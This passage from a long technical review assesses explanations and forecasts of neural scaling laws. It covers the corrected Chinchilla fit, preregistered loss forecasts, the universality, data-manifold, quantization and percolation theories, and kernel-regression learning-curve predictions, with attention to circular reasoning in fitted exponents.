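The original fit put *a* between 0.454 and 0.455, while the refit gives 0.513 with a standard error of about 0.02. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required around 600,000 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the uncertainty by refitting the curve to random resamples of their data, but each search for the best constants stopped close to where it started. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently recovered 115 runs and found an interval about 0.045 wide. It could reproduce the original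 narrow interval by starting every search from constants that already fitted the full dataset.

For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that gave the study its name, the original constants give an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, in line with two other methods in their paper, and the refit also gives about 20. Chinchilla's success is therefore not evidence for the published curve. Theorists used the published constants in their explanations of scaling laws, but any theory adjusted to give a data exponent of 0.28 was matching a value from a parameter search that had stopped too early.

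Exponents also depend on which parameters researchers count. Kaplan and colleagues earlier estimated a at 0.73, which favours much larger models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes much of the difference to Kaplan's team using small models and not counting embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. Simulating the Chinchilla study under those conditions gives an exponent close to Kaplan's.

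### Near-equal fits with different forecasts

The original Chinchilla constants came from a faulty search. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how much forecasts can differ when the search works well. They generated ten losses with 2% noise from two power laws joined in the middle, for budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations. They chose this shape so that several curves would fit it. The fitting errors of two curves of the form E + A/C^α differed by less than 0.12%, but the compute requirements they implied at 300 times the largest budget differed by a factor of 74.6.

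A better search for the constants would not have made the extrapolation reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei divided the possible constants into regions and discarded every region that could not contain a better fit. This proved that the better curve's fitting error was within 0.02% of the lowest possible. Among all curves with a fitting error within 1% of the lowest, predicted losses at 300 times the largest budget ranged from 0.120 to 0.239. The power laws that generated the data give about 0.045 there (own calculation), so all of these curves overestimated the true loss. The range covers uncertainty about the constants but not the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape.

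They then fitted the Chinchilla formula to four sets of real training runs, including Chinchilla's own and Delphi, an open family of models from the Marin project. For each set, they searched for constants that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's result but predicted the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the largest budget. The predicted compute needed to reach a target loss differed between the two extremes by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

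Part of this range comes from poor searches, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. But the search for extreme curves was also incomplete, so the full ranges could be wider. The factors are large partly because scaling curves are nearly flat close to the floor, where a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. They matter most for estimating the compute needed to reach a particular loss, and less for forecasting the loss from a fixed amount of compute.

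### Forecasts of larger training runs

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It said that it made the forecast shortly after training began and that the forecast was accurate. But it published the forecast and the result together, so outsiders had no earlier record to check.

Marin has since published forecasts in advance. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of Marin's Delphi models, a preregistered forecast predicted the final loss of the largest Delphi run to within 0.2%. That run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens and used 10²³ operations, about 300 times as much compute as the runs the forecast was based on.

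The 0.2% error is small compared with the expected improvement in loss. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a 300-fold increase in compute, to 10²³ operations, lowers the loss by about 0.38 (own calculation). On a loss of about 2, the error is 0.004, or roughly 1% of that reduction. The comparison is approximate because Delphi uses different data, but predicting no change in loss would have been far less accurate.

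The forecast succeeded even though Delphi is one of the four sets with ambiguous fits, probably because Marin uses a fixed recipe to set the model size, learning rate and other choices for each budget. Forecasting the loss of the next model in such a series is easier than predicting the loss for every combination of size and data. Because the recipe is fixed, the success supports the curve and the recipe together, but doesn't determine the five constants separately.

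In spring 2026, Marin published a second forecast, for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active at a time (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The actual loss was lower, which is better for the model but still a forecasting error, and preregistration makes that error visible.

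Extrapolation is less reliable when the training data changes with scale. The Chinchilla formula counts a repeated token the same as a new one and ignores differences in quality. *InfoLaw* (2026) proposes a formula that accounts for both. Its constants were fitted to models with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, and it predicted losses close to the measured ones for models of up to 7 billion. A traditional power law predicted losses that were too low at high compute. The comparison used runs left out of the fit, including some on mixtures of training text that were also left out, but it was not a public forecast.

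The fitted law also depends on which small runs are included. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), removing 16 high-loss runs from a set of 221 changed the fitted slope. When the law was then used to choose larger training configurations, the average excess loss fell from 0.091 to 0.039. Leaving out unusual runs can therefore be reasonable, but larger runs were needed to show that it helped.

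### A proposal to fix the exponents

None of these forecasts explains the exponents. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that nobody needs to fit them, because three general mechanisms determine them. In their formula, the loss is

L = c_τ / τ^(1/3) + c_m / m + c_ℓ / ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The width m is the length of the vector the network uses to represent each token, ℓ is the number of layers, and L₀ is the floor.

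The time exponent comes from softmax, the operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities. When one next token is much more likely than the rest, the network has to keep raising that token's score to approach the right probability, but the training signal weakens as the network gets closer. Liu and Gore argue that this part of the loss then falls as τ^(−1/3), which means that each time it halves, it starts falling 16 times more slowly (own calculation).

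The width exponent comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features' directions therefore overlap, which makes the features interfere with each other. Random directions in a network of width m have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

The depth exponent comes from averaging. If many layers make similar small corrections with independent errors, the combined squared error falls as 1/ℓ.

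The familiar scaling laws then follow. A transformer has N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters, and the best ratio of width to depth is the same for every N. At that ratio, N grows as m³, so the size term is proportional to N^(−1/3). If each step uses new text and the learning-rate schedules are comparable, D is roughly proportional to τ, so the data exponent is also one third. Loss above the floor then falls as C^(−1/6) when the compute budget C is divided optimally.

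This proposal avoids the most obvious kind of circularity because its exponents come from arguments about the network, not from a curve fit. The depth exponent is a partial exception, because the analysis allows either 1/ℓ or 1/ℓ³, depending on how the layers work together, and the choice of 1/ℓ relied on observations of trained language models.

### What the proposal leaves to be fitted

The three coefficients and the floor remain free parameters. Liu and Gore fit them to runs from three model families, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, and check the formula against the same runs. They do not test it on held-out data.

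The most impressive result concerns the time coefficient, c_τ, which varied by only about 5% when fitted separately to eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The theory implies that c_τ shouldn't depend on model size, and the fits could have shown otherwise. The Pythia evidence on width and depth is much weaker, because it comes from fitting three constants to only six models after excluding the two smallest.

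They also excluded the 10 Chinchilla runs with the fewest tokens, out of 245, and the 80 Farseer runs with the highest loss, out of 404, reasoning that the power laws should hold only after enough training. That reason is plausible, but they chose the number of exclusions that gave the smallest average standard error for the fitted constants. Standard errors shrink when the points lie closer to the assumed curve, so this rule favours removing runs that fit the proposed exponents poorly. The Farseer runs were also selected by their loss, which is the outcome being fitted. A minimum training length chosen in advance would avoid both problems.

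When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary on the remaining runs, they got:

| Models | Quantity | Proposed exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.333 | 0.31 to 0.37 (four models) |
| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.333 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Model size | 0.333 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.333 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |

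They describe these values as broadly consistent with the theory. The data exponents are close to one third, but the width exponent is about two standard errors from 1, and the Farseer size exponent is about three standard errors from one third. The depth exponent is so uncertain that it could be 0.6 or 1.4. They also note that the two published Chinchilla data exponents, 0.28 and 0.37, are close to one third. The 0.28 estimate shouldn't count as support, since it came from the search that stopped early.

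Their check of the compute exponent can't distinguish between nearby values either. They estimated the best loss at seven Chinchilla compute budgets, and a curve with an exponent of one sixth fitted these estimates with an R² of 0.9995. But if the losses followed that curve exactly over a similar range, a curve with an exponent of 0.15 would still fit them with an R² of about 0.9997 (own calculation). The seven estimates also came from smaller fits that already assumed exponents of one third.

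Liu and Gore argue that researchers should now concentrate on the coefficients, which determine how to divide a budget between parameters and tokens. Their values are still poorly determined. The same Chinchilla runs imply 36 tokens per parameter if the formula has separate terms for width and depth, but about 24 if it combines them into one term for model size (own calculation for the second figure). The recommended ratio depends on the cube of c_D/c_N, the data coefficient divided by the size coefficient, so a modest change in either coefficient changes the ratio substantially.

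### Telling one third from a nearby exponent

A proper test would fix the exponents at their proposed values, fit only the coefficients and the loss floor to small runs, and use the fitted curve to forecast much larger runs. It would then repeat the procedure with nearby exponents. Nearly all of these will also fit the small runs well, so the proposed exponents would have to give more accurate forecasts for the larger runs.

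Delphi covers a wide enough range of compute to distinguish the one-sixth law from a curve with an exponent of 0.15. Suppose losses follow the one-sixth law with the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to Chinchilla. Over the budgets of the small Delphi runs, a curve with an exponent of 0.15 and its own coefficient and floor can match those losses to within about 0.004. At 10²³ operations, its forecast is too low by 0.036, or 1.8% (own calculation). That gap would be detectable if the forecast error were as small as Marin's 0.2%. But Delphi's recipe lowers the learning rate for longer runs, so the test would have to calculate τ from the actual schedules instead of assuming that it is proportional to D.

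Success would support an exponent of one third but wouldn't establish that softmax causes it. Researchers could test the cause by changing how often different features occur in the data. Liu and Gore expect this to affect mainly the coefficients, whereas under theories that derive exponents from the data, the exponents should change too. Researchers could also make the network's target probabilities less peaked, which should weaken the softmax effect.

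Liu and Gore suggest that data-dependent exponents may apply early in training, before the network's predictions become peaked, and that an exponent of one third applies later. The idea is testable because researchers can measure how peaked the predictions are without looking at the exponent. But unless they decide beforehand how peaked the predictions must be, they could attribute any unfavourably low exponent to the early phase.

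### Unseen learning-rate schedules

The formula should also predict loss curves under learning-rate schedules not used in the fit. Liu and Gore write that once researchers have measured c_τ, they can predict the training curve for any schedule by calculating τ. Their data don't test this, because all the Pythia models followed the same kind of schedule, a short warm-up followed by a gradual fall to a tenth of the peak rate.

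τ depends only on the sum of the learning rates, so a run held at about 55% of the peak rate throughout would have the same final τ as a Pythia run of equal length (own calculation). The formula therefore predicts the same final loss for both. The losses may differ, however, because high learning rates make training noisy, and developers usually lower the rate towards the end to reduce the loss further. If the order of the rates also matters, the formula needs another term.

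The experiment would take little compute, since it needs only small models. Researchers could measure c_τ and the floor under one schedule, publish the predicted curves for several others, and then train the models. A constant-rate run and a run that ends with a rapid decay would be good choices, because they differ most in the part of training that τ might not capture.

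## Scaling exponents explained by data dimension or by the frequency of skills

Liu and Gore's exponents would be the same for almost any text. Two older theories instead derive the exponents from the data, one from the number of dimensions in which the data vary and the other from how often each skill is useful. Both depend on a number that is hard to measure directly. The easiest way to get it is to estimate it from the loss curve, but that would make the explanation circular.

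### From dimension to exponent

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat a network as a device that cuts the space of inputs into small pieces and uses a simple formula in each. Suppose the space is a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 1. Cutting it into smaller cubes with sides of length s gives

N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d)

If the formula in each piece is linear and the true function is smooth, the gap between them is proportional to s². The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, so

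L ∝ N^(−4/d), or α ≈ 4/d

A tenfold increase in N cuts the loss by 90% when d = 4, but by only about 21% when d = 40.

To apply this to networks, Sharma and Kaplan assume that N is the number of parameters. ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions, and their number of parameters limits how many pieces they can adjust independently. The dimension d is that of the data manifold, a surface that contains only the variation relevant to the task and has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. Because a network can learn an unusually simple function faster, the theory implies α ≥ 4/d, with equality in typical cases.

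*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to dataset size. With D training examples, the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the data exponent should also be about 4/d.

### Measuring the dimension

Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that the theory "would be tautological" for real data without an independent measurement of d. To get one, they pass examples through a trained network and record the activations of its last hidden layer. For each example, they divide the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, the share of examples for which this ratio is below μ is

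1 − μ^(−d)

The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.008 in 90 (own calculation). High dimensions are therefore hard to tell apart. In tests on artificial data, the method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually underestimated higher dimensions.

The measurement doesn't use the loss or the exponent, so the agreement between d and 4/α isn't guaranteed. But the measurement uses the trained network, and training affects d. Sharma and Kaplan cite earlier work in which better image classifiers had lower dimensions. They also suggest that errors in the method could favour the theory, because the method underestimates d where data are sparse, and those regions contribute little to the loss.

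In Sharma and Kaplan's experiments, the data dimension d changed by only about 10% between small and large networks. Researchers could therefore measure d on one small network and use it to forecast the scaling exponent α for larger ones. Sharma and Kaplan instead compared d with α after training the whole series of networks.

### Tests with a chosen dimension

The best evidence comes from experiments in which both teacher and student are neural networks. Sharma and Kaplan built random teachers that used between 2 and 19 input features and trained students of many sizes on unlimited data. The dimension measured in the students was almost exactly 4/α.

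The number of input features is a more independent measure of dimension, because the researchers set it before training, but it fitted less well: plotted against 1/α, it gave a slope of 5.48 instead of 4. They suspected that some random teachers computed functions too simple to make full use of their inputs. In a second experiment, they generated 5,000 teachers and kept the least linear, which lowered the slope to 4.61. They selected teachers without using the students' losses, so the improvement isn't circular, though they call the selection method ad hoc.

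Two further tests changed the predicted exponent in ways that fitting the dimension could not have accounted for. If the loss is the error raised to the power p instead of squared, the exponent should be 2p/d. Experiments with d at about 7 confirmed this. The other test summed the outputs of separate teachers with different inputs. A student can learn each part separately, so the exponent should depend on the dimension of the largest part, not the total dimension. With three teachers of three inputs each, the measured dimension was about 9, but 4/α was about 3. This supports the mechanism, but it also means that researchers can't predict the exponent from a measured dimension unless they know how the task divides into parts.

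### Image classifiers and GPT-2

On CIFAR-10, the measured dimension of small image classifiers matched 4/α well. Sharma and Kaplan also cite results from two other groups that used more powerful networks. One measured an exponent of about 0.5 for the error rate, and the other measured a dimension of about 8, which agrees with 4/0.5. The networks differed, so this is an imperfect test, but neither group was trying to confirm the theory.

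The results on the other image datasets are less convincing. On three of them, the losses in Sharma and Kaplan's experiments didn't follow clear power laws. Bahri and colleagues found that dataset-size exponents followed 4/d in teacher-student experiments, but they called the relation "less clear" for standard images. They also found that merging image classes into broader ones left the exponents unchanged, but adding noise to the images changed them. This fits a theory in which the geometry of the inputs matters most.

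For language models, the theory passed only a weak test. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 corresponds to a dimension of about 53, and the theory's inequality allows any dimension above that. The last layer of a small GPT-2 model gave more than 90. The first attention layer gave 50 to 80, which would have looked like a match. Choosing that layer because it matched the exponent would have been circular, and Sharma and Kaplan declined to use it because its activations don't capture what the model needs to predict the next token.

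The gap is probably larger than it looks. The theory predicts that a language model's loss falls towards a floor, but the exponent of 0.076 comes from a fit without a floor. The refitted Chinchilla curve includes one and has a model-size exponent of 0.348, which corresponds to a dimension of about 11.5. For a dimension of 90, the theory guarantees only that the exponent is at least 0.044 (own calculations). The comparison is rough because Chinchilla used different text and models.

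### Dimension without the trained network

An estimate of d from the data alone would be more clearly independent. But d should count only variation that matters for the task, and raw pixels or words also vary in irrelevant ways. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) estimates d from passages of text represented as vectors, though such vectors usually come from a trained network too. It then compares the predicted data exponents with those of language models trained on web text, database code and children's stories. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) still estimates d from the hidden layers of language models.

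For linear models, Bahri and colleagues offer a cleaner measurement that doesn't require d. They compute features from the data before any training and measure how quickly the variance of those features falls from the most variable direction to the least. If the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^(−(1+a)), the loss should fall with exponent a. Their experiments supported this, but the labels came from an artificial teacher. For text, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives data exponents from correlations between words and from how predictable the next word is.

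*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calculates the data dimension d from the scaling exponent α of published loss curves, using d = 2/α. This gives about 5.7 for Chinchilla and a lower dimension for mathematics than for language. The paper calls the differences consistent with the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real data lie on low-dimensional surfaces. But the formula only restates each exponent as a dimension, so any set of exponents would have produced some ordering.

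Researchers can also choose the conversion formula. Sharma and Kaplan's version gives twice the dimension for the same exponent. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* uses 2/(2 + d) for the data exponent. For the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.366, this gives a dimension of about 3.5, compared with 10.9 from 4/d (own calculation). A measured dimension therefore tests the theory only if researchers choose the formula beforehand.

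### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead of geometry. They propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, which they call quanta, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. A model either has a unit or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th most common skill is needed with probability

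p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

then a model with the first n skills still fails on the text that needs the rest. Adding up their probabilities gives a loss above the floor proportional to n^(−α). Each skill arrives suddenly, but the average over many skills falls smoothly.

Further assumptions connect n to model size and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N. If a model needs a minimum number of examples of each skill, the rarest skill it can learn is the one for which D·p_n equals that minimum, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)). A similar argument applies to training steps, if rarer skills take proportionally longer. The exponents for model size, data and steps are then

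α_N = α, α_D = α_S = α / (α + 1)

These relations can be tested without identifying any skills, because the model-size exponent predicts the data exponent. Michaud and colleagues found published exponents too messy to settle the question, but thought Chinchilla's were slightly closer to their formula than to equal exponents. After the correction to the Chinchilla fit, the exponents are closer to equal. The original model-size exponent of 0.339 predicts a data exponent of 0.253, not far from the published 0.285. The refitted value of 0.348 predicts 0.258, but the refitted data exponent is 0.366 (predictions are own calculations). The formula cannot give a data exponent larger than the model-size exponent, so on these figures at least one of its assumptions fails for Chinchilla.

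### Comparing the loss curve with clustered gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the skill frequencies directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they calculated the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would affect the loss. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so the researchers grouped them and treated each group as a skill. Many groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continued a sequence.

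They then ranked the groups by size and compared the slope of the resulting curve with the one implied by the loss:

| Source | Slope of skill frequency against rank | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of six Pythia models, fitted without a floor | −1.083 | 0.083 |
| Sizes of gradient clusters, ranks 100 to 1,000 | −1.24 | 0.24 |

The cluster sizes are computed without the loss curve, so comparing the two is a real test. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of the slope at 0.2 or more, which covers the gap of 0.16. But α is the slope's absolute value minus 1, so a modest error in the slope is a large relative error in α. The measurement therefore constrains α only weakly. It is compatible with both 0.24, where halving the loss above the floor takes about 18 times as many parameters, and 0.083, where it takes about 4,200 times as many (own calculation).

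The method also returned a slope of about −1.1 on artificial data whose true slope was −1.4. If it flattens the curve for language too, the true slope is steeper than −1.24 and the gap is wider. The choice of tokens is another problem, because the smallest model already predicts them well, whereas the exponent depends on rarer skills that only larger models learn.

The figure from the loss curve is also uncertain. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the same Pythia losses with a floor, which the quantization model includes, and the exponent nearly doubled. That would move the expected slope to about −1.16 and make the agreement with the clusters look better, even though nobody had measured the skills more accurately.

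### What synthetic data can prove

With synthetic data, researchers set the skill frequencies themselves instead of inferring them from the loss. Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. They made the frequency of the k-th subtask proportional to k^(−1.4). Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

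The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the measured exponents differed from the predictions. With α = 0.4, the theory predicts a training-step exponent of 0.29, and the measured value was 0.45. The researchers point out that rare subtasks took less extra time than expected, with learning time proportional to p^(−0.81) instead of 1/p. This alone raises the prediction only to about 0.35 (own calculation). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the model predicts α_N well but usually underestimates α_S. For Pythia, the theory overestimates the step exponent. The model-size exponent implies a value of 0.077, and Michaud and colleagues measured 0.037 to 0.06.

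Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, used an even simpler task, in which a network had to reproduce whichever of 1,000 tokens it received. They set the frequency of the k-th token proportional to k^(−t), where t is the tail index. Their theory gives a data exponent of (t − 1)/t, which is the quantization model's formula with t = α + 1. It gives an exponent of (t − 1)/(tβ) for training steps, where β describes how strongly training favours common tokens.

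| Tail index t | Data exponent, predicted | Measured | Step exponent, predicted with β = 2.03 (own calculation) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.231 | 0.240 | 0.114 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.340 | 0.164 | 0.15 |
| 1.7 | 0.412 | 0.430 | 0.203 | 0.19 |
| 1.9 | 0.474 | 0.490 | 0.233 | 0.19 |
| 2.1 | 0.524 | 0.550 | 0.258 | 0.21 |

The exponents predicted from the data were off by 0.015 on average, while guessing the mean of the five measured values would be off by 0.096 (own calculation). The predictions did not use the loss. But the measured exponent was always higher than the predicted one, so the error is systematic.

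The agreement is also puzzling. The formula assumes infinitely many patterns, but the task had 1,000. Zou and colleagues assume that a network learns a token once it has appeared in the training data. For t = 1.5, more than 90% of the tokens should have appeared by 100,000 samples, so the loss should fall about 50-fold between 1,000 and 100,000 samples. But an exponent of 0.34 means it fell only about fivefold (own calculations). The networks had probably not finished learning the tokens they had seen. Training length also grew in proportion to the dataset, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of data. Repeating it with a much larger vocabulary and a fixed, long training time would show whether the formula holds for the reason given.

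The step exponents are weaker evidence, because β = 2.03 comes from the same set of experiments. Even with that advantage, the predictions were off by 0.029 on average, slightly more than the 0.025 from guessing the mean (own calculation). When Zou and colleagues worked backwards from each measured exponent, β ranged from 1.65 to 2.49, although they describe it as an invariant and their derivation for simplified networks requires it to be at least 2. For model size, they also used the experiments to estimate the rate at which extra capacity lets a network learn more tokens.

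### An exponent from percolation theory

In the models above, the skill frequencies are assumed or chosen. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) derives them from percolation theory, which describes how randomly placed links join points into clusters. Brill imagines a grid of all possible inputs and links neighbouring points if the same rule handles both. With few links, the clusters are small. Above a critical density of links, one cluster dominates, and Brill identifies this case with Sharma and Kaplan's data manifold. At the critical density, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and each cluster acts as one of Michaud and colleagues' skills.

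For data with six or more dimensions, percolation theory fixes the power law, giving α = 1 and a data exponent of 0.5 without any fitting. This exponent is clearly higher than either Chinchilla estimate. Brill treats 0.5 as a theoretical limit and concludes that language models could still use data more efficiently. On that reading, a lower measured exponent can't refute the theory. The theory also assumes that real data lie near the critical density, and Brill defends this by arguing that other datasets would be useless or very inefficient to learn from.

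The predicted exponent for model size depends on how researchers count the model's independent adjustments. It is 1 if every parameter counts as one adjustment, but 0.387 if the number of adjustments grows with the network's width. The second value is close to the observed 0.35, but without an independent reason to count that way, the match is weak evidence. Brill also tested the theory on simulated clusters, using a model that predicts each point's value from the nearest known point. The loss curves matched the theory well. Brill fitted a scale factor to each cluster, but the theory fixed the exponents.

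### Power-law loss without power-law data

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that a power law in the loss need not come from one in the data. They generated sequences from random walks on a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 edges. All nodes had similar numbers of edges, so neither the frequencies of nodes nor those of steps between them followed a power law. Two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node still had losses that followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for dataset size. Exponential curves with the same number of fitted constants had mean squared errors about 7 times larger for model size and 24 times larger for dataset size.

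A simple baseline that counts how often each point follows another helps to explain part of this. Its expected loss exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to 1/D, whatever the frequencies are. Averaging over more examples is therefore enough to produce some power-law improvement with data. The baseline doesn't explain why the transformers improved more slowly than 1/D, or why loss falls with model size.

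The synthetic experiments show that power-law frequencies can produce power-law loss. The random-graph result shows that power-law loss can also arise without them, so researchers can't infer the frequencies from the loss alone. Applying the quantization model to the random graph's model-size exponent of 1.03 would give skill frequencies proportional to k^(−2.03), but the actual frequencies were nearly equal. The data-manifold theory doesn't obviously apply either, because the graph's points are separate symbols, not positions on a smooth surface.

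Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted exponents changed with the range of points included, and that the graph results depended on a careful search for good training settings. They also acknowledge that power laws might develop inside the network during training even when the data have none.

Their other experiments suggest that the data still matter. They trained transformers on increasingly realistic texts, starting with one in which each word depends only on the word before. The model-size exponent was 0.98 for that text, 0.55 and then about 0.50 for text generated by small transformers, and about 0.50 for real web text. The data exponents changed less. But on the same web text, a different way of scaling the weights and learning rates gave a model-size exponent of 0.35. The two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, so the cause is uncertain. Either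 way, a theory that predicts the exponent from the data alone has to specify which training method it applies to.

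## Learning curves predicted from statistics of the data

A learning curve shows how test error falls as the training set grows. Predicting one from the data alone requires an exact account of how the training method uses the data, and researchers have the best such account for kernel regression. This method predicts the label of a new input by combining the training labels according to a kernel, which is a fixed measure of similarity between two inputs. This amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed features, as a very wide network does in lazy training.

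### Test error from the covariance of images

Earlier theory could calculate the test error of kernel regression from two lists of numbers. The first, the kernel's eigenvalues, measures how readily the method learns each of a series of patterns. The second measures how much of each pattern is in the target, the function to be learned. Researchers usually found the eigenvalues by computing the similarity of every pair among thousands of examples and decomposing the resulting matrix. *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) replaced this step with a formula that needs only the covariance of the inputs, which describes how much they vary in each direction.

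The formula treats the inputs as if they followed a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of a bell curve. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the covariance eigenvalues, which are the variances along the data's main directions. Let z₁, z₂ and so on be an input's coordinates along those directions, each rescaled to have a variance of 1. The patterns are then products of Hermite polynomials, a standard series that begins 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2. A pattern with degree a₁ in the first direction, a₂ in the second and so on has the eigenvalue

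λ = c_k · v₁^(a₁) · v₂^(a₂) · …, where k = a₁ + a₂ + …

The constants c_k depend on the kernel and on the typical length of an input. Suppose the covariance eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and the kernel has c₀ = 1, c₁ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.01:

| Leading term of the pattern | Calculation | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | c₀ | 1 |
| z₁ | c₁ × 1 | 0.1 |
| z₂ | c₁ × 0.5 | 0.05 |
| z₁² | c₂ × 1² | 0.01 |
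| z₁z₂ | c₂ × 1 × 0.5 | 0.005 |
| z₂² | c₂ × 0.5² | 0.0025 |

Patterns with larger eigenvalues take fewer examples to learn. The share of a pattern's squared error that remains after training is roughly

(κ / (λ + κ))²

where κ is a threshold that falls as the number of examples grows. A pattern whose eigenvalue equals κ still has a quarter of its error, and one whose eigenvalue is nine times κ has 1%. The theory adds up the remaining error over all patterns, adds the label noise and multiplies the total by a factor for overfitting. Both κ and that factor follow from the eigenvalues, the number of examples and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Nothing in the calculation comes from a measured test error.

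Karkada and colleagues proved their formula for Gaussian inputs in two limiting cases and then tested it on real images. They used CIFAR-5m (more than five million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals and even digits from odd ones, and the predicted curves followed the measured ones closely. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the theory also predicted the absolute number of examples needed to bring the error below 0.5, which is harder to get right than the number's growth rate. The paper shows the agreement in plots and not as an average error. Baseline predictions that assumed equal variance in every direction were clearly worse.

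### The part played by labels and by choices of setting

Despite the paper's title, predicting the error on real tasks also requires labels. Karkada and colleagues used 80,000 labelled examples to estimate how much of each of 30,000 patterns the target contained. These estimates are still independent measurements, because the labels describe the target, not how well any model learns it. They also don't depend on the kernel, so researchers can reuse them for several kernels. But anyone with 80,000 labelled examples could run the regression itself, so the result is valuable as an explanation, not as a way to save labels.

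The accuracy of the predicted learning curves influenced the choice of estimation method. Karkada and colleagues first tried ordinary linear regression, which predicted poorly, and then a faster step-by-step method, which was often far off on real labels. They kept a third method, which removes the overlap between polynomials before measuring them, and they name accurate learning curves as its major strength. They also had a reason that doesn't depend on the curves. Real images are not exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap and the second method counts some of the target twice. Even so, a fair out-of-sample test would use new datasets with the third method fixed in advance.

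The formula fails under three conditions:

- The kernel is too narrow, meaning that similarity drops off over distances that are short compared with the spread of the data. Complicated patterns then get eigenvalues that are too large.
- The data have too few effective dimensions. This number is (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …), or 1.8 in the example above (own calculation). A kernel called the Laplace kernel needs about 20, whereas the smoother Gaussian kernel works with far fewer.
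- The data are not Gaussian enough. Predictions got worse from CIFAR-10 to SVHN to the handwritten digits of MNIST, and were worst for a table of mushroom characteristics.

Researchers can check the first two conditions before training, so they can anticipate failures there. The third has no precise definition yet, so it could be used to excuse a bad prediction afterwards. Karkada and colleagues also adjusted some datasets to better meet the conditions, by partly evening out the variances and rescaling every image to the same length. For the Laplace kernel on real labels, the rescaling was necessary for the predictions to agree with experiment.

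Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) later proved, in *Learning between the peaks*, that the same eigenvalue formula becomes exact for polynomial kernels on Gaussian data as the effective dimension grows. They also show how much uneven variance can reduce the number of examples needed. If the data have 1,000 dimensions and the variance of the j-th direction is proportional to j^(−0.5), a quadratic target that lies mainly along the highest-variance directions takes on the order of 1,000 examples to learn, compared with a million if all the variances were equal (own calculation from their scaling rule, which ignores constants).

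### The order in which neural networks learn

Kernel theory doesn't cover networks that learn their own features, but its eigenvalues might still predict which patterns such networks learn first. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer networks on one polynomial at a time, using Gaussian data and CIFAR-5m images, and recorded how long each took to bring its error down to 0.1. The eigenvalues predicted the times well, and the relationship was

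training time ∝ λ^(−1/2)

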